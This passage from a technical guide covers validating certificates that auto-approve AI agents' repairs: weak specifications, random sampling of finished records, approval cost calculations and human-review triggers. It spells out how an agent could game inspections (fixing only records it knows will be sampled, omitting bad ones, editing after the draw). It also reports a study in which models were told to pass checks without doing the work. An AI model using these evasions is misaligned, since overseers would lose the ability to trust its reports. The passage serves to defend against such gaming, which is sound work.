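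They also wrote small proofs by hand, each testing whether a specification allowed a particular behavior, and ran an automatic check for outputs that a specification leaves unconstrained. Using all three techniques, they found ten errors in six verified systems, although mutation testing provided hints in only two of them. In a blockchain protocol, two errors made the specification too weak and a third made it too strong. The errors canceled out, so the main proof still passed. Fixing one fault in a certificate can expose another in the same way, so the manager should rerun all the test repairs after every change.

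In the migration, suppose an honest repair passes the condition "every record passes the trial run". The manager adds "and the bank confirms that each account belongs to its supplier", and the repair still passes. The original condition therefore left out something that clearly matters and that honest work delivers. The repair might also pass if the manager added "and the records are in alphabetical order", but that doesn't matter and can be ignored.

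The manager can also delete one part of the condition and check the hollow repairs again. If no verdict changes, either that part is redundant or the set contains no hollow repairs of the kind that part is meant to stop.

### Looking for a second result that passes

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, turn the search for weak conditions into something a program can check. For a starting state $x$, let the set of results that the specification allows be

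$$A(x) = \{\,y : Post(x,y)\,\}.$$

They call a specification weak if $A(x)$ contains more than one result for some valid $x$, and strong if it contains exactly one for every valid $x$. To prove that a specification is weak, they supply a second program that satisfies it and an input on which the two programs give different outputs.

One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder. Its specification has the same fault as Cowbell Packing's and requires only that the result be at least 0. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes.

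Silva and colleagues supplied evidence of this kind for 3,910 specifications, 91.3% of it automatically. Their results contradicted the existing labels in 16.3% of cases. In one part of the collection, 70.2% of the specifications labeled strong were weak. In another part, labeled by hand, 19 of the 20 errors were weak specifications labeled strong. Reading a condition and finding it convincing is therefore poor evidence that it is strong.

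A certificate shouldn't require all successful repairs to produce identical results, because two honest repairs may write different log entries. The manager can require agreement only on what matters. If $B(y)$ is the set of bank details in end state $y$, the test is whether

$$Post(x,y_1) \wedge Post(x,y_2) \Rightarrow B(y_1)=B(y_2).$$

The trial run fails this test because it accepts both the correct account numbers and a version with two of them swapped. Passing the test wouldn't prove a condition right, since one that requires zeros in every bank field would also pass by allowing only one set of bank details.

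Tests like these can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) warns that catching a faulty program proves only that the specification rejects at least one wrong output. *Intent Formalization* (2026) adds that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

### Sampling finished work

The next step is to inspect what accepted repairs actually delivered. Only a full inspection can guarantee that every record is good, as *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans* notes, but a random sample takes much less work. If a share $p$ of the records is hollow, $n$ random checks find at least one hollow record with probability

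$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of hollow records | 60 checks | 60 checks by an inspector who recognizes 80% of hollow records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 91% |
| 1% | 45% | 38% |

If 1% of records are hollow and the inspector recognizes every hollow record it checks, it takes 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures are for independent draws. Drawing 60 different records from a set of 1,000 raises the chances by at most about one percentage point.

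Even if 60 sampled records are all good, almost 5% of the migration could still be hollow at 95% confidence, which would leave nearly 50 suppliers unpaid. The manager is more likely to catch hollow records by focusing on those the repair changed. If there are 50 hollow records, all among the 600 repaired ones, the manager has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one by checking 60 of the 600. A few more checks should cover the other 400, in case the repair damaged them.

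The draw must happen after the work is finished. If the agent knows in advance which 60 records the inspector will read, it can correct those, fill the other 540 with zeros and pass every time. The agent must also have no influence over the draw. If it supplies the list of finished records, it can leave out the bad ones. If it can edit records after the draw, it can correct only the chosen ones.

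So the manager should first save a copy of the finished records where the agent can't change it. A random generator that the agent can't predict or control should then pick suppliers to inspect from the approved list. Like SpecBench's hidden tests, the inspection should check something the agent couldn't tailor its work to, for instance by asking suppliers to confirm their account numbers. The best time to inspect is after reconciliation and before the agent archives the old data, while mistakes are still easy to correct.

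Records from one repair tend to be good or bad together, because the same script usually produced them. Sixty records from one migration are therefore weak evidence about the next repair. To judge the certificate, the manager should sample whole repairs that the certificate has accepted.

### When automatic approval is worth it

Let $h$ be the share of proposed repairs that are hollow, $a_H$ the share of hollow repairs that the certificate accepts and $a_G$ the share of honest ones it accepts. The share of accepted repairs that are hollow is then

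$$q = \frac{h\,a_H}{h\,a_H + (1-h)\,a_G}.$$

Suppose 10% of proposals are hollow, and the certificate accepts 30% of those and 90% of the honest ones. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 3 hollow repairs and 81 honest ones, so $q = 3/84$, or about 3.6%. If a hollow repair costs the company 20,000, each automatic approval has an expected loss of about 714, so a fully reliable review that costs 500 is worthwhile.

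If the manager improves the certificate until it accepts only 10% of hollow repairs, $q$ falls to 1/82 and the expected loss to 244, so automatic approval is now cheaper than a review, which costs 500. The two options break even when $q$ equals the cost of a review divided by the cost of a hollow repair, here 500/20,000, or 2.5%. With the other figures unchanged, that happens when the certificate accepts about 21% of hollow repairs. A test in which the certificate accepted 2 of 20 hollow repairs wouldn't settle the decision, because the true rate could be 28%, which is above break-even.

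Honest repairs that the certificate rejects also cost money. The table assumes that a person reviews every rejected repair and approves the honest ones. The last two columns give the total cost per 100 proposals.

| Hollow repairs accepted | Honest repairs accepted | Approve accepted repairs automatically | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 68,000 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 90% | 29,000 | 50,000 |
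| 10% | 40% | 51,500 | 50,000 |

In the last row, the certificate is so strict that reviewing its rejections uses up all the money it saves. If nobody reviews them, the company loses the value of the rejected honest repairs instead. If each honest repair would have saved 10,000, a certificate that rejects 9 of them in every 100 proposals costs the company 90,000, which is more than the three hollow repairs cost in the first row.

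The manager can measure $q$ directly by reviewing every accepted repair at first and recording which ones are hollow. To show with 95% confidence that the true share of hollow repairs is below 2.5%, the manager needs 119 accepted repairs in a row with none hollow. Even if the true share is 1.2%, the chance of such a run is only about 23%. A company with few repairs may therefore never gather enough evidence to stop reviewing every one, and a company with thousands should keep reviewing a random share after it stops reviewing them all.

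### Agents that search for what passes

The main objection to this calculation is that it treats hollow repairs as if they arrived at random. An agent that tries many plans and submits one that passes will find the hollow plans the certificate accepts, including kinds that nobody thought to write by hand. The manager may then greatly underestimate $a_H$ from the sample.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much difference a determined search makes. They had GPT-5.6 Luna look for ways past the automatic checks on agents' tasks and fix the weaknesses it found, for up to 15 rounds. They then told a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to pass the checks without doing the work. The table covers 102 command-line tasks.

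| State of the checks | Cheating succeeded | Cheating succeeded when the agent could read the checks | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved out of the agent's reach | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Also repaired over 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Repaired without validating the fixes | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The repairs helped a lot, but an agent that could read the repaired checks still got past them in most attempts. Zeng and colleagues told the model to cheat, so these rates measure its ability to find ways past the checks rather than how often it would look for them without being told to.

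If we use the two rates for the repaired checks as $a_H$ and keep the other figures unchanged, the expected loss per approval is 294 if the agent can't read the checks and 1,445 if it can. The same certificate would justify automatic approval in the first case and a review of every repair in the second. The loss would be even higher if searching also raised the share of hollow proposals.

Before accepting a fix, Zeng and colleagues normally had a model review it, replayed known honest solutions and had an agent attempt the task afresh. Without these precautions, the checks stopped slightly more cheating but rejected far more honest attempts, as the last row of the table shows. The fresh attempts were useful because the known solutions didn't cover every honest way to do the task. One proposed fix accepted all 11 known solutions but would have blocked a new honest one.

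After testing the certificate with handwritten repairs, the manager should have an agent attack it and let that agent read every condition. When Zeng and colleagues denied the attacking model this access during the repair rounds, Claude Opus 5 later got past the repaired checks in 91.2% of attempts when it could read them, compared with 63.1%. The approval calculation should use the success rate of a new attack on the finished certificate. If that rate is too high, reviewing every repair is still better.

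### Repairs that should return to a person

Some repairs make the test results irrelevant or would make a mistake too harmful. A person should decide whether to approve these repairs, even if they pass.

| Change in the repair | Reason for a new approval |
|---|---|
| A different target condition, or a new assumption | The manager tested a certificate that promised something else |
| Fewer items on the list | The other conditions protect only the items still on it |
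| A new measure of progress | Nobody can compare its value with the progress made before, so the agent could keep starting again |
| An irreversible step | A later inspection can find the mistake but can't undo it |

Tewari's theory sets a threshold for how much damage a plan can take before an agent should stop repairing it. For approval, though, which part of the plan changed matters more than how much of it changed. A repair that rewrites all the cleaning actions can go through automatically if it keeps the target, the list and the measure, but a repair that removes even one supplier should not.

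Irreversible steps change the approval calculation because they can make a hollow repair more costly. Suppose archiving destroys the only correct copy of the bank details, so that a hollow repair costs 200,000 instead of 20,000. With the better certificate, the expected loss rises from 244 to 2,439, nearly five times the cost of a review.

Every trigger adds to the reviewer's workload, and a tired reviewer may start approving repairs without reading them properly. With the original certificate, only about one accepted repair in 28 is hollow, so the reviewer would mostly see good repairs. If the reviewer catches less than 70% of the hollow ones, a review that costs 500 prevents less than 500 in losses. The manager can measure what share the reviewer catches by adding some of the handwritten hollow repairs to the queue, while making sure that none of them runs.

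Narrow approval triggers also help. Removing suppliers from the list should require approval, but adding them needn't. An agent may change how it counts preparatory actions as long as the count of unfinished suppliers stays the same. The manager could also approve a type of exclusion in advance, such as duplicates that the finance department has confirmed. One review just before archiving, the irreversible step, can cover all the repairs made up to that point, and the reviewer can use the random sample's results instead of reading every plan.
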